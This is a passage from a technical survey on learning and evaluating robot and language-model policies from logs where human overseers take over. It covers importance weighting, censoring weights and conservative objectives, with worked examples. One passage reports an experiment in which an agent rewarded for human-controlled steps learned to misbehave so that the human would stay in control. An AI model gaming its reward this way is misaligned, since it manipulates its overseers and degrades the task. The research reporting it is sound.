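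The weights multiply over several steps. Suppose a trip crosses three ledges, with the same agent and overseer on each. The mean squared weight is 6.17³ = 235, so 10,000 logged trips are worth about 43 trips by the agent alone. Only about two of the logged trips contain three fast steps. Each has a weight of 1,000, and together they represent the 2,160 such trips that the agent would make alone. Per-decision weights help with the earlier rewards. With them, the log is worth about 1,620 trips at the first ledge and 263 at the second, but still only 43 at the third.

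Weighting can sometimes work even when a robot task lasts hundreds of steps. At steps where the overseer never intervenes, b equals π and the weight is 1. Only steps where a takeover is possible add to the variance, so a log with a few such steps per trip may be usable.

Precup and colleagues also proposed tree backup, a method that doesn't use b. It weights the observed outcome by the agent's probability of the executed action, and adds the current estimates for the other actions, weighted by the agent's probabilities of those actions. If the overseer plays slow on the ledge, the two-step target for the shortcut is 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × Q(fast), which is −0.2 once the estimate for fast is correct. Ordinary two-step Q-learning gave 0.88. Precup and colleagues prove that tree backup converges when values are stored in a table, even if the behaviour policy is unknown and changes over time, as long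 as every action in every state keeps appearing in the data. Because the agent's probabilities multiply along the trajectory, distant rewards soon have little influence and the method relies on bootstrapping again.

### Dropping, censoring or reweighting the takeovers

When a log contains takeovers, we can choose what to weight. Simply deleting the human's steps leaves a selected sample, whose average on the ledge is 0.74.

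Weighting the steps can correct for the selection. The analyst still deletes the human's steps, but gives each remaining agent step the weight 1/(1 − g(s,a)), the inverse of the probability that the overseer accepted it. The overseer accepts every slow proposal and one fast proposal in ten, so slow steps get a weight of 1 and fast steps get a weight of 10. The weighted total over a thousand visits is 400 − 600 = −200, or −0.2 per visit. The analyst must know the gate but doesn't need a model of the human's driving, because the estimate doesn't use any of it.

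The third option weights every step by π/b, whoever was in control. The mixed behaviour policy b depends on both the gate and the human policy, so the analyst has to know both or estimate b directly.

| Weighting | Slow, human (540) | Slow, agent (400) | Fast, agent (60) | Estimate | Needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human steps dropped | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.74 | takeover flag |
| Inverse of acceptance | 0 | 1 | 10 | −0.2 | flag and gate |
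| Full mixture | 0.43 | 0.43 | 10 | −0.2 | gate and human policy |

The last two rows are closely related. The acceptance weight is 1 for 400 of the 940 slow steps and 0 for the other 540, and the average, 0.43, is the mixture weight. Sharing the weight among all slow steps lowers the variance a little. The mean squared weight per visit is 6.17 with the full mixture and 6.4 without the human's steps, so 10,000 trips over three ledges have an effective sample size of 43 or 38, respectively. A model of the human policy therefore helps very little on the ledge.

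The human's steps matter more when the agent has to continue after a takeover. The acceptance method normally ends a trip's record at the first takeover, because the human has influenced every state after it. Only 0.46³, or about 10 per cent, of trips over three ledges finish without a takeover. Mixture weights can make the whole trip usable, including what the agent does after it regains control.

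If takeovers are unrelated to the proposal, the weights on a single ledge are unnecessary. For example, an overseer who takes over at random on 54 per cent of a thousand visits leaves 184 slow and 276 fast agent steps, and their unweighted average is −0.2.

### Censoring weights in clinical trials

The acceptance method comes from medical statistics, where patients often leave the treatment a trial assigned to them. Statisticians call a patient's record censored if observation ends before the outcome. In *Correcting for noncompliance and dependent censoring in an AIDS clinical trial*, Robins and Finkelstein (2000) analyzed a trial of two drugs for preventing a form of pneumonia in people with AIDS. Many patients had stopped or switched therapy, and the standard comparison of the groups as assigned found no significant difference in survival (p = 0.32). Robins and Finkelstein treated patients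 as censored when they first stopped or switched, and reweighted the rest with estimators that Robins had introduced in 1993. With the weights, they found evidence that one of the drugs, bactrim, improved survival.

A switch in a trial closely resembles a takeover, because the aim is to estimate what would have happened without it. *Adjusting for switches to multiple treatments* describes the weights as giving more influence to patients who did not switch but resembled those who did. Similarly, in the ledge example, the 60 fast steps that the overseer allowed represent the 540 that the overseer stopped.

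Xuan, Mt-Isa and colleagues (2025), in *Using inverse probability of censoring weighting to estimate hypothetical estimands*, set out the calculation step by step. A logistic regression estimates the probability p_k that a patient who has not yet switched does so at visit k, given their characteristics and medical history. The weight at visit v is then

W_v = Π_(k=1..v) 1/(1 − p_k)

The method requires that every patient have some chance of not switching, that the model of who switches be correct, and that the data include every factor that affects both switching and the outcome. For takeovers, the same kind of regression could predict the overseer's decision from the state, the proposed action and recent events.

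Statisticians often replace the 1 in the numerator with the average probability of not switching, so that the weights vary less. Xuan and colleagues give an example where this stabilisation goes wrong. Half of the remaining control patients in a two-month trial switch treatment after the first month, leaving 240 patients, who have 60 events, such as deaths, in the second month. A weight of 2 restores the 480 patients and 120 events that the trial would have had without switching. A stabilised weight of 1 leaves the second month under-represented. This is harmless if the treatment works equally well in both months. In this example it works only in the first, so an analysis that assumes a constant effect overstates how well the treatment works.

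In a simulation study with 144 scenarios, Xuan and colleagues found that stabilisation made estimates more precise in most cases but could increase bias when the outcome model was wrong. A critic that shares parameters between early and late steps could have the same problem if takeovers are concentrated late in a trip.

### Estimating the human policy and the mixture

The analyst has to estimate π_h and g from the log. In a small problem, counting is enough. The human chose slow in every takeover on the ledge, so the estimated human policy always goes slow there. The estimate of the gate is the share of each kind of proposal that the overseer rejected. If the program did not store proposals, the analyst can still estimate b from the executed actions, 940 slow and 60 fast, without separating the human's actions from the agent's.

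In larger problems, behaviour cloning fits a model to the logged actions. *BEE* describes an earlier robot-training system, SiLRI, that fits a model of human behaviour in each state to noisy corrections. SiLRI uses the model to set how strongly the policy imitates the human, but such a model could also supply π_h in the mixture formula.

*Importance Sampling Policy Evaluation with an Estimated Behavior Policy* (Hanna, Niekum and Stone, 2019) reports the surprising result that an estimated b often does better than the true one, provided the estimate comes from the same log that supplies the returns. The ledge example shows why. If a log happens to contain 50 fast steps instead of 60, the true weights give −0.10. The estimated probability of fast is 0.05, so its weight rises to 12 and the estimate becomes exactly (400 − 600)/1,000 = −0.2. The estimated weights correct for how often each action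 occurred in the log, including the part due to chance, but not for luck in the rewards or in the environment's response.

Hanna and colleagues prove that the estimator is biased in finite logs but converges to the right value if the model class contains the true behaviour policy. They also prove that its variance in large logs is no higher than with the true probabilities. In a 4-by-4 grid world, using estimated probabilities improved every weighting method they compared. Fitting the behaviour policy on a separate dataset, or on the log plus extra data, worked less well than fitting it on the log alone.

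They also let the estimated policy depend on past states and actions, although the true policy depended only on the current state. In a five-state problem, this made the estimates far more accurate once the logs were large. With small and medium logs, only the version without history gave more accurate estimates than the true probabilities did.

*Demystifying the Paradox of Importance Sampling with an Estimated History-Dependent Behavior Policy* (Zhou, Hanna and colleagues, 2025) explains both effects. An estimated behaviour policy works like a built-in prediction of the return, so the weights have to correct only the prediction's errors, as in doubly robust estimators. A longer history allows a finer prediction, which lowers the variance in large logs, but it also gives the model more to fit, which adds bias in small ones. For n trajectories of T steps whose single-step weights are at most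 C, the variance falls as 1/n. The bound on the additional error falls faster, as 1/n^1.5, but contains the factor C^(2T), which is a million when C = 10 and T = 3. An estimated policy is therefore riskiest when the log has few trajectories and the task takes many steps.

For takeovers, including history often does more than reduce variance. Zhou and colleagues' main theoretical results assume that the true behaviour policy depends only on the current state, and many overseers break that assumption. Suppose the first ledge, with h = 0.9 as before, is followed by a second. On the second ledge, the overseer overrides 90 per cent of fast proposals if the machine went fast on the first, but lets everything through if it went slow. Fast steps make up 57 per cent of the log at the second ledge, close to the agent's own 60, so a model without history assigns weights near 1 there. Multiplying them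 by the weights from the first ledge gives an estimate of 0.38 for the second, but the true value is −0.2. The error arises because the first-ledge weights give more influence to fast steps, which were followed by an alert overseer, and the model doesn't account for that alertness. A model that includes the previous action recovers −0.2.

### Pooling several behaviour policies

Takeover logs usually contain more than two policies, because the agent changes during training and several people may supervise it. *Infinite-horizon Off-Policy Policy Evaluation with Multiple Behavior Policies* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2019) pools data from several policies and fits a single mixed policy to it, without needing to know which policy produced each step or how many policies there were. In each state, the mixed policy is the average of the behaviour policies, weighted by each one's share of the visits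 to that state.

Their estimator also avoids the product of weights. It multiplies each reward by π(a|s)/b(a|s) and by a second ratio, d_π(s)/d_b(s), which compares how often the agent alone would visit the state with how often the state appears in the log. The program learns this second ratio by requiring that visits to each state match the arrivals from the states before it. In the three-ledge example, every trip reaches every ledge, so the second ratio is 1. At each ledge, the mean squared weight stays at 6.17 and 10,000 trips have an effective sample size of about 1,620.

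This also solves the problem of the overseer who relaxes. The estimator gives −0.2 using only the overall share of fast steps at the second ledge, with no record of what happened on the first. Zhou and colleagues prove that adding history to this kind of weight raises its error in large samples.

Pooling also has a statistical advantage. Chen and colleagues prove that if the analyst knew which policy produced each step and weighted each group separately, the best possible combination of the groups would have the same form as the pooled estimator. But the ratio of state visits is unknown even when every policy is known, and learning it in a robot task with camera images may be as hard as training a critic.

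### Continuous actions and few human steps

An analyst can estimate probabilities by counting when there are only two actions, as on the ledge, but a robot arm's action is a list of numbers, and the log may never contain the same action twice. The analyst must then fit a probability density, a curve whose height shows how concentrated the actions are around each value. The weights divide by this height, so small errors in the tails, where the curve is low, can change them greatly. Suppose a person's steering corrections follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, but the fitted curve has a standard deviation of 0.8. At a distance of 3 from the centre, the fitted density is a tenth of the true one, which makes the weights ten times too large.

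Takeovers make the fit harder because, in the same state, the agent's actions may cluster around one value and the human's around another. A single bell curve fitted to both peaks between them, where there may be no data. The human's cluster often contains few steps, since good training makes takeovers rare, and those steps may come from several people with different habits.

Hanna and colleagues ran into some of these difficulties even without takeovers. On two simulated robots, Hopper and HalfCheetah, they fitted a bell curve to the actions, with its centre set by a neural network. The network that best predicted held-out actions gave a lower error in the value estimate than the true probabilities did on both robots, though the difference on HalfCheetah was not statistically significant. But on Hopper, a smaller network that predicted the actions less well gave about 25 per cent less error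 than the best predictor, so a good fit to the actions doesn't guarantee a good value estimate. As training continued, the estimate drifted from too high to too low, and they found no reliable rule for when to stop.

An analyst who has the agent's own probabilities can limit the weights by building b from its parts. By the mixture formula, b(a|s) is at least π(a|s)(1 − g(s,a)), so no weight can exceed 1/(1 − g(s,a)), however poor the human model is. Because this bound depends on the gate, the gate is the part worth estimating carefully. There are far more data for it than for the human policy, since every step shows whether a takeover occurred, including the many steps without one.

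### Clipped weights

Many practical systems avoid huge weights by capping them. The best-known example is V-trace, which Espeholt, Soyer and colleagues (2018), in *IMPALA*, developed for training a game-playing agent on many machines at once. The machines that collect data run a slightly outdated copy of the policy, and V-trace corrects for the lag. Its target for the value of a state is

v_s = V(s_s) + Σ_t γ^(t−s) (c_s ⋯ c_(t−1)) ρ_t [r_t + γV(s_(t+1)) − V(s_t)]

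where ρ_t = min(ρ̄, π/b) and c_t = min(c̄, π/b). The term in brackets is the surprise at step t, the difference between what happened and what the critic expected. The two caps have different effects. Lowering c̄ reduces how far a surprise travels back along the trajectory, which affects only the speed of learning. Lowering ρ̄ changes the answer. The estimates then converge to the value of a policy between π and b, which chooses each action in proportion to min(ρ̄·b(a|s), π(a|s)).

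On the ledge at h = 0.9, the cap has the following effect:

| Cap ρ̄ | Value of the ledge | Effective sample size of 1,000 visits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.74 | 919 |
| 2 | 0.54 | 659 |
| 5 | 0.14 | 293 |
| 10 | −0.2 | 162 |

With a cap of 1, the estimate is no better than after deleting the human's steps, because min(b, π) is 0.4 for slow and 0.06 for fast, the same as the shares of visits on which the agent's own action went through. The cap must exceed 1.67 before the estimate ranks the detour, which is worth 0.6, above the shortcut. A designer who only needs the right ranking can therefore set the cap well below 10, but forecasting the unaided value requires the full weight of 10.

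Clipping suits the case Espeholt and colleagues had in mind, in which the two policies are a few updates apart and most ratios are near 1. But an attentive overseer produces large ratios for the actions that matter most. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* cites an analysis showing that V-trace needs some fresh data from the current policy to keep its variance bounded. During supervised training, even the newest data come from b, so the agent must run without an overseer for a while to produce such data.

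### Expert and model steps in language-model training

The same problem now arises in language-model training, where an action is a token, a short piece of text, or a whole step such as a call to a software tool, and the state is everything written so far. A stronger model often writes part of the trajectory. Because the overseer is then a program, the gate and the expert's probabilities are available in principle, but many methods still don't use them.

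Yan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason under Off-Policy Guidance*, trained models on maths problems with eight solutions per problem, seven by the model itself and one by a stronger "expert" model, DeepSeek-R1. Their formula weights each expert token by the model's probability divided by the expert's. In practice they set the expert's probability to 1, because the two models divide text into tokens differently and existing datasets don't include the probabilities. This would be correct only if the expert had been certain to choose each token. The weight becomes the model's own probability of the token, so tokens with a low probability have little effect on training, even though they may be the ones the model most needs to learn.

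To counter this, Yan and colleagues replace the weight x with x/(x + 0.1). The factor on the training signal rises from 0.01 to 0.083 for a token with a probability of 1 per cent, and falls from 0.9 to 0.09 for a token with a probability of 90 per cent. The method scored 6.4 points higher on average than earlier reinforcement learning methods on six maths benchmarks. *On-Policy RL Meets Off-Policy Experts* (2025) also notes that the expert's probabilities are often unknown, and uses a weight that is low for tokens the model finds either very likely or very unlikely. Weights of this kind affect how much the model learns from each token. They may be excellent for training, but they don't turn an expert's text into a sample of what the model would write.

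Hsieh, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeMix*, built a close analogue of a human takeover for models that operate software. At each step the model proposes an action, a judge accepts or rejects it, and an expert model replaces it if rejected. The model then learns to imitate the expert at every step, with full weight on steps where the judge rejected the proposal and a lower weight where the judge accepted it. Compared with training on expert demonstrations, success rates rose by up to 8 points on one benchmark and 10 on another. These are again trust weights. Censoring weights would not work here, because the judge lets no rejected action through on the main trajectory. Hsieh and colleagues also execute the rejected action on a side branch and record the state it leads to, but a takeover log from a real road has no such branch.

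Other designs make the correction easier by choosing a convenient gate. In *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (2025), an expert takes over a programming task at a random turn, so the timing of the takeover does not depend on whether the model's proposals are good or bad. *Selective Expert Guidance for Effective and Diverse Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) samples each token from an explicit mixture of the model's and the expert's distributions, giving the expert more weight where the model is uncertain. The mixed behaviour policy and the full mixture weights are therefore known exactly.

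Even with known probabilities, weighting each token by its own ratio corrects only part of the bias. *FlashREINFORCE* (2026) explains that these weights correct the choice of action at each stored history, but the histories still come from the policy that produced the data. If going slow on the ledge led to a further stretch of path, single-step weights would not correct for the data reaching that stretch too often. *Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) multiplies the ratios up to the current token, which is the per-decision weight of Precup and colleagues, and proves that this removes the bias, but the variance then returns. *Let the Batch Decide, On- or Off-Policy* (2026) warns that a few tokens that were unlikely under the behaviour policy can dominate the update. *FlashREINFORCE* therefore keeps the single-token ratio and accepts or rejects whole trajectories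 to limit the remaining error.

The same gap affects the agent's own steps after a takeover. *MOER* (2026) lets a model complete solutions that an expert began. It treats these completions as off-policy too, because the model would rarely have reached those beginnings by itself and the training keeps only correct completions. Earlier methods treated them as the model's own data. Similarly, a robot that regains control after a rescue takes its own next steps, but from a state the human put it in.

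### What the log must record

All of these weights assume that the gate and the human's actions depend only on information in the log. Xuan and colleagues point out that no statistical test can confirm this, because the log doesn't contain the missing factors. On the icy ledge, where the overseer sees the ice and blocks 90 per cent of fast proposals on ice and none elsewhere, the plain average of the log is 1.15 and the unaided value is −0.2. Weights that ignore the ice multiply the fast steps by 0.6/0.33 = 1.8, but most of those steps were on dry ground, so the estimate rises to 1.27, further from the unaided value. If the log records the ice, the censoring weights for fast steps are 1 on dry ground and 10 on ice, and the estimate matches the unaided value of −0.2.

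## Conservative and behaviour-regularised objectives

Importance weighting is meant to recover how the agent would act alone, but it needs probabilities that few robot teams record. Conservative and behaviour-regularised methods have an easier goal, which is to keep the agent away from actions for which the log contains little evidence. The exact values and probabilities of those actions then matter much less. Conservative objectives do this by adjusting the critic's estimates, and behaviour regularisation does it by limiting the policy. Both come from offline reinforcement learning, where the agent learns from a fixed log and cannot try actions itself.

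### Why critics overrate unseen actions

HIL-SERL's critic can overestimate the value of actions that rarely appear in the logs, and the actor then chooses them more often. *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) describes the same problem in fixed logs, where the agent can never correct an overestimate by trying the action.

Suppose ten untried actions are all worth 0, and the critic's errors on them are independent with a standard deviation of 0.3. The highest of the ten estimates will average about 0.46. The actor picks that action, and bootstrapping passes the overestimate back to earlier steps.

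### The conservative penalty

Conservative Q-learning adds a term to the critic's usual loss. With π for the agent policy and b for the policy that produced the log, the program minimises

α (E_a~π[Q(s,a)] − E_a~b[Q(s,a)]) + ½ E[(Q(s,a) − y)²]

where y is the ordinary target, with the next action drawn from π, and α sets the strength of the penalty. The first expectation lowers the estimates of actions the agent would choose, and the second raises those of actions in the log. For an action that is equally common in both, the two cancel. The program only has to sample from the current policy and from the log, so it needs neither the takeover flag nor a formula for b.

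In a table, the minimum follows from setting the derivative for each action to zero, which gives α(π − b) + b(Q − y) = 0, or

Q(s,a) = y − α (π(a|s)/b(a|s) − 1)

This agrees with the penalty in Kumar and colleagues' theorem. The ratio is the importance weight from the previous section, but the loss uses it without anyone having to calculate it, and it determines a deduction instead of a multiplier. On the ledge at h = 0.9, the fast action has a ratio of 10 and gets a deduction of 9α, while the slow action has a ratio of 0.43 and gets a bonus of 0.57α.

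| Penalty weight α | Slow | Fast | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | −1 | −0.2 |
| 0.1 | 1.06 | −1.9 | −0.72 |
| 0.5 | 1.29 | −5.5 | −2.79 |

Kumar and colleagues prove that, if α is large enough to cover the sampling error, the estimated value of the policy as a whole does not exceed its true value, with high probability. Estimates for individual actions can still be too high, as the estimate for slow is here. The true value here is the unaided value, because the next action comes from π. The penalty leads to an underestimate of the shortcut's value, which logged returns and inflated critics overestimate.

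With a table and 60 logged fast steps, the estimate is already right at α = 0, so the penalty only makes it worse. The penalty is a useful safeguard when the estimate is a network's guess. If a network failed to distinguish the two actions and gave fast a value of 0.94, a deduction of 0.9 would lower the estimate to 0.04, and the detour would rank above the shortcut again. The average deduction for a policy that has learned to go slow is only 0.06α.

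The present agent's average deduction is 5.17α per ledge. This is α times the mean squared importance weight minus 1 (6.17 − 1), so the quantity that makes importance weighting imprecise also sets the size of the deduction. Over three ledges, the deductions add up to 15.5α, while the mean squared weights multiply to 235. Conservative methods therefore work better on long tasks, but their estimates have a bias that depends on the designer's choice of α.

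The penalty depends on how rare an action is, which does not always match how misleading its data are. On the icy ledge, where the overseer sees the ice and the agent doesn't, fast makes up 33 per cent of the log, has a ratio of only 1.8 and seems to return about 1.45. At α = 0.1 the estimates are 1.37 for fast and 1.04 for slow, so the agent still prefers fast, although the true average return for fast is −1. The opposite problem occurs on the ordinary ledge at h = 1, a case the theorem excludes. There, no logged outcome constrains the estimate for fast, so the penalty lowers it without limit.

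Conservative methods are often criticised as too pessimistic. Kim and Oh (2026), in *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, reduce this pessimism with targets that use several logged steps at once, and report consistently better results than one-step methods on a standard offline benchmark. Their estimates are closer to the value of the policy that produced the data. For a takeover log that value is 0.88, so the human's rescues would account for some of the reduction in pessimism.

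### Learning only from logged actions

*Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning* (Kostrikov, Nair and Levine, 2021) introduced implicit Q-learning, which never evaluates an unseen action during training. It fits a state value V(s) to the Q-values of the logged actions with the same asymmetric loss as *ROVE*, so a higher τ moves V from the average of these values towards the highest. It then trains Q(s,a) towards r + γV(s'). Kostrikov and colleagues keep V separate from Q so that a lucky transition doesn't make an action look better than it is.

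On the ledge at h = 0.9, V is 0.88 at τ = 0.5 and 0.95 at τ = 0.7, the typical setting according to *From Suboptimal to Optimal* (2026). Neither figure is close to the unaided value. This is a problem only if someone reads V as a forecast of unaided performance, because the method is designed to learn the best behaviour that the data support.

The program learns a policy by imitating each logged action with weight exp(β(Q − V)). In the tabular case, the new policy is proportional to b(a|s)·exp(βQ(s,a)), so it shifts the log's action proportions towards actions with higher Q. *Test-time Offline Reinforcement Learning on Goal-related Experience* (2025) describes β as controlling the balance between copying the log and acting greedily. It also mentions a simpler alternative, proposed by Fujimoto and Gu in 2021, which trains the actor on the critic as usual but adds a behaviour-cloning penalty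 for departing from the logged action.

### Which policy to stay near

An ordinary offline log has one behaviour policy, so "stay close to the data" has a clear meaning. In a takeover log, it could mean staying close to the mixture, the human alone or the agent's earlier policy. The choice matters a good deal, as the table shows by using each policy as b in the formula above, with β = 1 and correct values. The last column covers an overcautious human who blocks fast steps that would return 1.5.

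| Policy to stay near | Fast under that policy | Fast after training, if it returns −1 | Fast after training, if it returns 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture | 6% | 1% | 10% |
| Human alone | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Agent's earlier policy | 60% | 17% | 71% |

The mixture reflects how strict the gate is, so a more attentive overseer makes it harder for the agent to go fast, regardless of the return from doing so.

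Regularising the policy toward the human's behaviour alone keeps the agent's proposals out of the reference policy, but human data still exist only where the gate gave the human control. As with human-gated DAgger, there are no human data on the choice of route, so a model fitted to the human's actions would have to guess which route the human would take.

The agent's earlier policy does not reflect the gate. Regularising towards it pulls the learned policy towards going fast 60 per cent of the time, and takeovers influence the result only through the critic. Using the earlier policy as the reference makes sense mainly if it was already competent.

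### Raising the human's action and lowering the agent's

Li and colleagues' driving method, HACO, applies the conservative idea directly to takeovers. It uses no reward. At each takeover the critic's loss lowers the value of the agent's proposal a_n and raises that of the human's action a_h:

I(s,a_n) · (Q(s,a_n) − Q(s,a_h)) + (Q(s,a) − y)²

The indicator I is 1 during a takeover and 0 otherwise, a is the executed action, and y is the discounted value estimate for the next state plus a bonus for varied behaviour. Because y includes no reward, Q is a proxy value that reflects the human's preferences rather than a return. HACO lowers the values of exactly the proposals that the overseer rejected, whereas ordinary conservative Q-learning lowers the value of any action the agent would take more often than it appears in the log.

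Peng, Mo and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation*, replace the difference with fixed labels, +1 for the human's action and −1 for the overridden one:

(Q(s,a_h) − 1)² + (Q(s,a_n) + 1)²

Multiplied out, this is twice HACO's difference plus the squares of both values and a constant. The squares stop the values from growing without limit. The effect is easy to calculate if the trip ends after the ledge and every step counts equally:

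| Share of fast proposals overridden | HACO, slow | HACO, fast | Proxy value propagation, slow | Proxy value propagation, fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.21 | −0.5 | 0.30 | −0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.29 | −4.5 | 0.36 | −0.9 |
| 0.99 | 0.30 | −49.5 | 0.37 | −0.99 |

With fixed labels, the value of fast is −h, so the critic has learned the gate. In HACO, the value is minus half the odds of an override, which grow sharply as the overseer becomes more reliable. This agrees with an ablation by Peng and colleagues in the driving simulator CARLA. With the plain conservative loss, success fell from 73 to 27 per cent, and the values became so large that the agent's and the human's actions were hard to tell apart.

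Neither method uses the actual returns. The detour has a proxy value of 0 because nobody intervenes there, so an agent that has learned to go slow prefers the shortcut. It would still prefer the shortcut if the detour returned 2.

An agent can also learn to seek human help for its own sake. In a preliminary experiment, Peng and colleagues gave a reward of 1 for every human-controlled step, and the agent learned to misbehave so that the human would stay in control. HACO applies a penalty at the first step of each takeover, equal to 1 minus the cosine similarity between the agent's action and the human's, so the penalty is small if both were steering in roughly the same direction. Without this penalty, the agent drove straight for the edge of the road and never completed a test. With a constant penalty of 1, it learned not to move at all. Li and colleagues attribute this to late takeovers,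 which led to penalties for actions that were already correct.

HACO reached 83 per cent success on unseen roads after 30,000 steps, about 8,300 of them under human control. Conservative Q-learning, trained on 36,000 steps of human demonstrations, reached 11 per cent. Those demonstrations contained no takeovers and hardly any mistakes, so the comparison is weak evidence of how conservatism performs on mixed data.

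Proxy value propagation reached 86 per cent in the same simulator with 40,000 steps, 14,600 of them human-controlled. HACO reached 14 per cent in that comparison, down from 83 per cent in the earlier paper. The two papers share three authors, so unfamiliarity with the method probably does not explain the drop. The later experiment used a keyboard instead of a steering wheel, and HACO had a single run. Differences between operators and devices may affect results as much as differences between algorithms.

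Peng, Liu and Zhou (2025), in *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots*, add a behaviour-cloning penalty that keeps the policy near the human's actions, while the critic lowers the value of rejected proposals. They trained a four-legged robot and a delivery robot from scratch in 15 minutes each, with about 7 minutes of supervision. In four corridor tests, the delivery robot succeeded in 85 to 100 per cent of trials, against 25 to 60 per cent for plain imitation with a similar amount of human data. They did not run the older method on the robots, so how much the penalty contributed there is unknown. In simulation, the new version needed less expert help.

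### Loosening the constraint where humans are inconsistent

All these losses assume that the human's action is the right one. Zhao, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions*, assume this only where people act consistently. Their method, SiLRI, fits a bell curve to the human's actions in each state, from demonstrations and takeovers together. The curve's centre μ_β is the reference, and its standard deviation σ_β determines how far the policy's average action μ_π may stray:

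‖μ_π(s) − μ_β(s)‖ ≤ κ · σ_β(s)

Where people always make the same movement, the policy has to stay close to it. Where they fumble, the limit is loose and the critic has more influence. A separate network outputs a weight λ(s) for each state, which rises while the policy exceeds the limit and decays once it complies. The actor minimises

(−Q + λ(s)·‖π(s) − β(s)‖²) / (1 + λ(s))

where β(s) is the fitted human action. In the two tasks for which Zhao and colleagues plot λ, its average rose above 1 at first and later settled near 0.3, so training moved from imitation towards reward.

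The limit in the training loss, 6σ_β + 0.1, is looser than it looks because it applies to the squared distance between the policy's action and the human's. With actions scaled from −1 to 1, the policy may differ from the human by up to about 0.32 even where people are perfectly consistent (σ_β = 0).

SiLRI reached 90 per cent success in at most half the time that HIL-SERL needed, a saving of 18 minutes. Zhao and colleagues then ran 15 trials per task on four of their eight real-robot tasks, and repeated them while moving the object during the attempt:

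| Task | HG-DAgger | HIL-SERL | SiLRI | SiLRI, object moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closing a bin | 93% | 93% | 100% | 93% |
| Pushing a T-shaped block | 53% | 27% | 67% | 47% |
| Hanging up a decorative knot | 53% | 0% | 100% | 53% |
| Picking up a spoon | 87% | 47% | 87% | 80% |

HG-DAgger, which only imitates, was ahead for the first ten minutes. On the knot task it later dropped to 40 per cent as clumsy corrections accumulated. An ablation on the bin task shows the same trade-off. Without the imitation term, SiLRI learned almost as well but took about 13 minutes longer. With a fixed imitation weight of 0.5, it started just as fast but then got worse.

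The operators also followed a written procedure. After a severe deviation, they were to let the robot continue until time ran out, and to step in early only if it went wrong twice in the same place. Zhao and colleagues found that frequent takeovers slowed learning. The procedure adds failures to the log, and a critic is hard to train without them. Every method in the comparison benefited from the procedure.

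SiLRI's bell curve depends on the state alone. If a person nudges the arm from wherever it was heading, different proposals lead to different corrections, and SiLRI counts that variety as inconsistency. *BEE*, from September 2026, starts from a large pretrained robot policy that stays frozen, and learns small adjustments to its proposals. A correction model predicts the difference between the human's action and the proposal, with a mean and a variance for each component of the action. The constraint is

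(1/D) Σ_i (a_i − â_i)²/σ_i² ≤ ε

where â is the proposal plus the predicted correction and D is the number of components. On the phone-charging task ε was 0.3, which allows an average deviation of about 0.55 standard deviations. The human's corrections there varied roughly three times as much in the least consistent arm joint as in the most consistent one, and a single limit per state can't express this. A further penalty keeps the action near the frozen proposal, so *BEE* stays near the human and the agent's earlier policy at once.

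Its average success rate across three real tasks and one simulated task was 91.2 per cent, compared with 38.8 per cent for the frozen policy alone and 57.5 per cent for RLT, another method that learns from corrections on top of a frozen policy. Humans controlled 30.5 per cent of the training steps, against 49.0 per cent with RLT. On the task of hanging up a snack packet, success rose from 0 to 85 per cent. Removing the proposal from the correction model's input reduced success on that task more than removing the whole model, which is good evidence that corrections depend on proposals.

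SiLRI and HIL-SERL both scored 0 per cent on the two tasks where *BEE* compares them, with operators in control more than 90 per cent of the time. Both had to learn long tasks in 45 or 90 episodes without a pretrained policy, so these results mostly show the value of pretraining.

The correction model also has a selection problem. It learns only from proposals that a human overrode, but the program applies the constraint in every training state. The model therefore has no examples of cases where the human would have accepted the proposal and no correction was needed. The penalty for deviating from the frozen proposal may reduce the resulting error.

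### Choosing actions by their worse outcomes

GAINS, which Zhang and colleagues published in August 2026, applies pessimism when choosing actions during training. Its critic estimates 25 quantiles of each action's return, because takeovers at inconsistent moments can give the same action quite different results. The reward is 10 for a success and −1 for the step just before a takeover. To act, the agent samples several candidate actions from its policy and executes the one with the highest average return over the lower quantiles, usually the bottom 50 or 70 per cent.

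Suppose one action yields 10 with probability 0.8 and −1 with probability 0.2, and another always yields 6. The risky action has the higher mean, 7.8, but averages only 5.6 over the worst half of its outcomes. An agent that compares actions by that average picks the safe one. If the agent averages over the worst 70 per cent instead, the risky action scores 6.9 and the agent picks it.

In a simulated task of arranging boxes, GAINS reached 94 per cent success. Removing its pessimistic action selection lowered success by 13.4 per cent and added 28 safety violations on average. With too little caution, at a threshold of 90 per cent, success stayed below 80 per cent. Too much caution also lowered success on a simpler task, where a threshold of 10 per cent gave a success rate 10 per cent lower than a threshold of 70 per cent after 4,000 training steps. In Zhang and colleagues' simulations, people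 chose when to step in but trained programs supplied the corrections, so these results do not cover clumsy human actions.

GAINS is pessimistic about actions whose outcomes vary, whereas conservative Q-learning penalises actions that are rare in the data. An action with only three logged outcomes, all good, can have a narrow range of estimated returns, so GAINS may treat it as safe.

### When the human is overcautious

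All these methods rely to some extent on the overseer's judgement. Suppose that judgement is wrong and going fast returns 1.5, but the overseer still blocks 90 per cent of the fast proposals. The best policy is then to go fast every time. The log contains evidence for this in 60 fast steps that returned 1.5 each, and Q-learning would use that evidence.

Conservative Q-learning estimates 1.5 − 9α for fast and 1 + 0.57α for slow, so it ranks slow higher once α exceeds about 0.05. If training continues on the old log at α = 0.1, the 9α deduction for fast shrinks as the policy chooses fast less often, and the agent settles on going fast about a third of the time. If the agent instead keeps collecting data under the same overseer, only one in ten of its fast proposals gets through, so the deduction stays at 9α and the agent stops choosing fast altogether. At h = 1 the data contain no fast steps,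 so a pessimistic method cannot learn the value of going fast.

The proxy values are even worse because they don't depend on returns. The fast option still gets −4.5 or −0.9. SiLRI imposes its tightest limit here because an overseer who always goes slow is perfectly consistent. Its reliability test detects hesitation but not a shared or habitual mistake.

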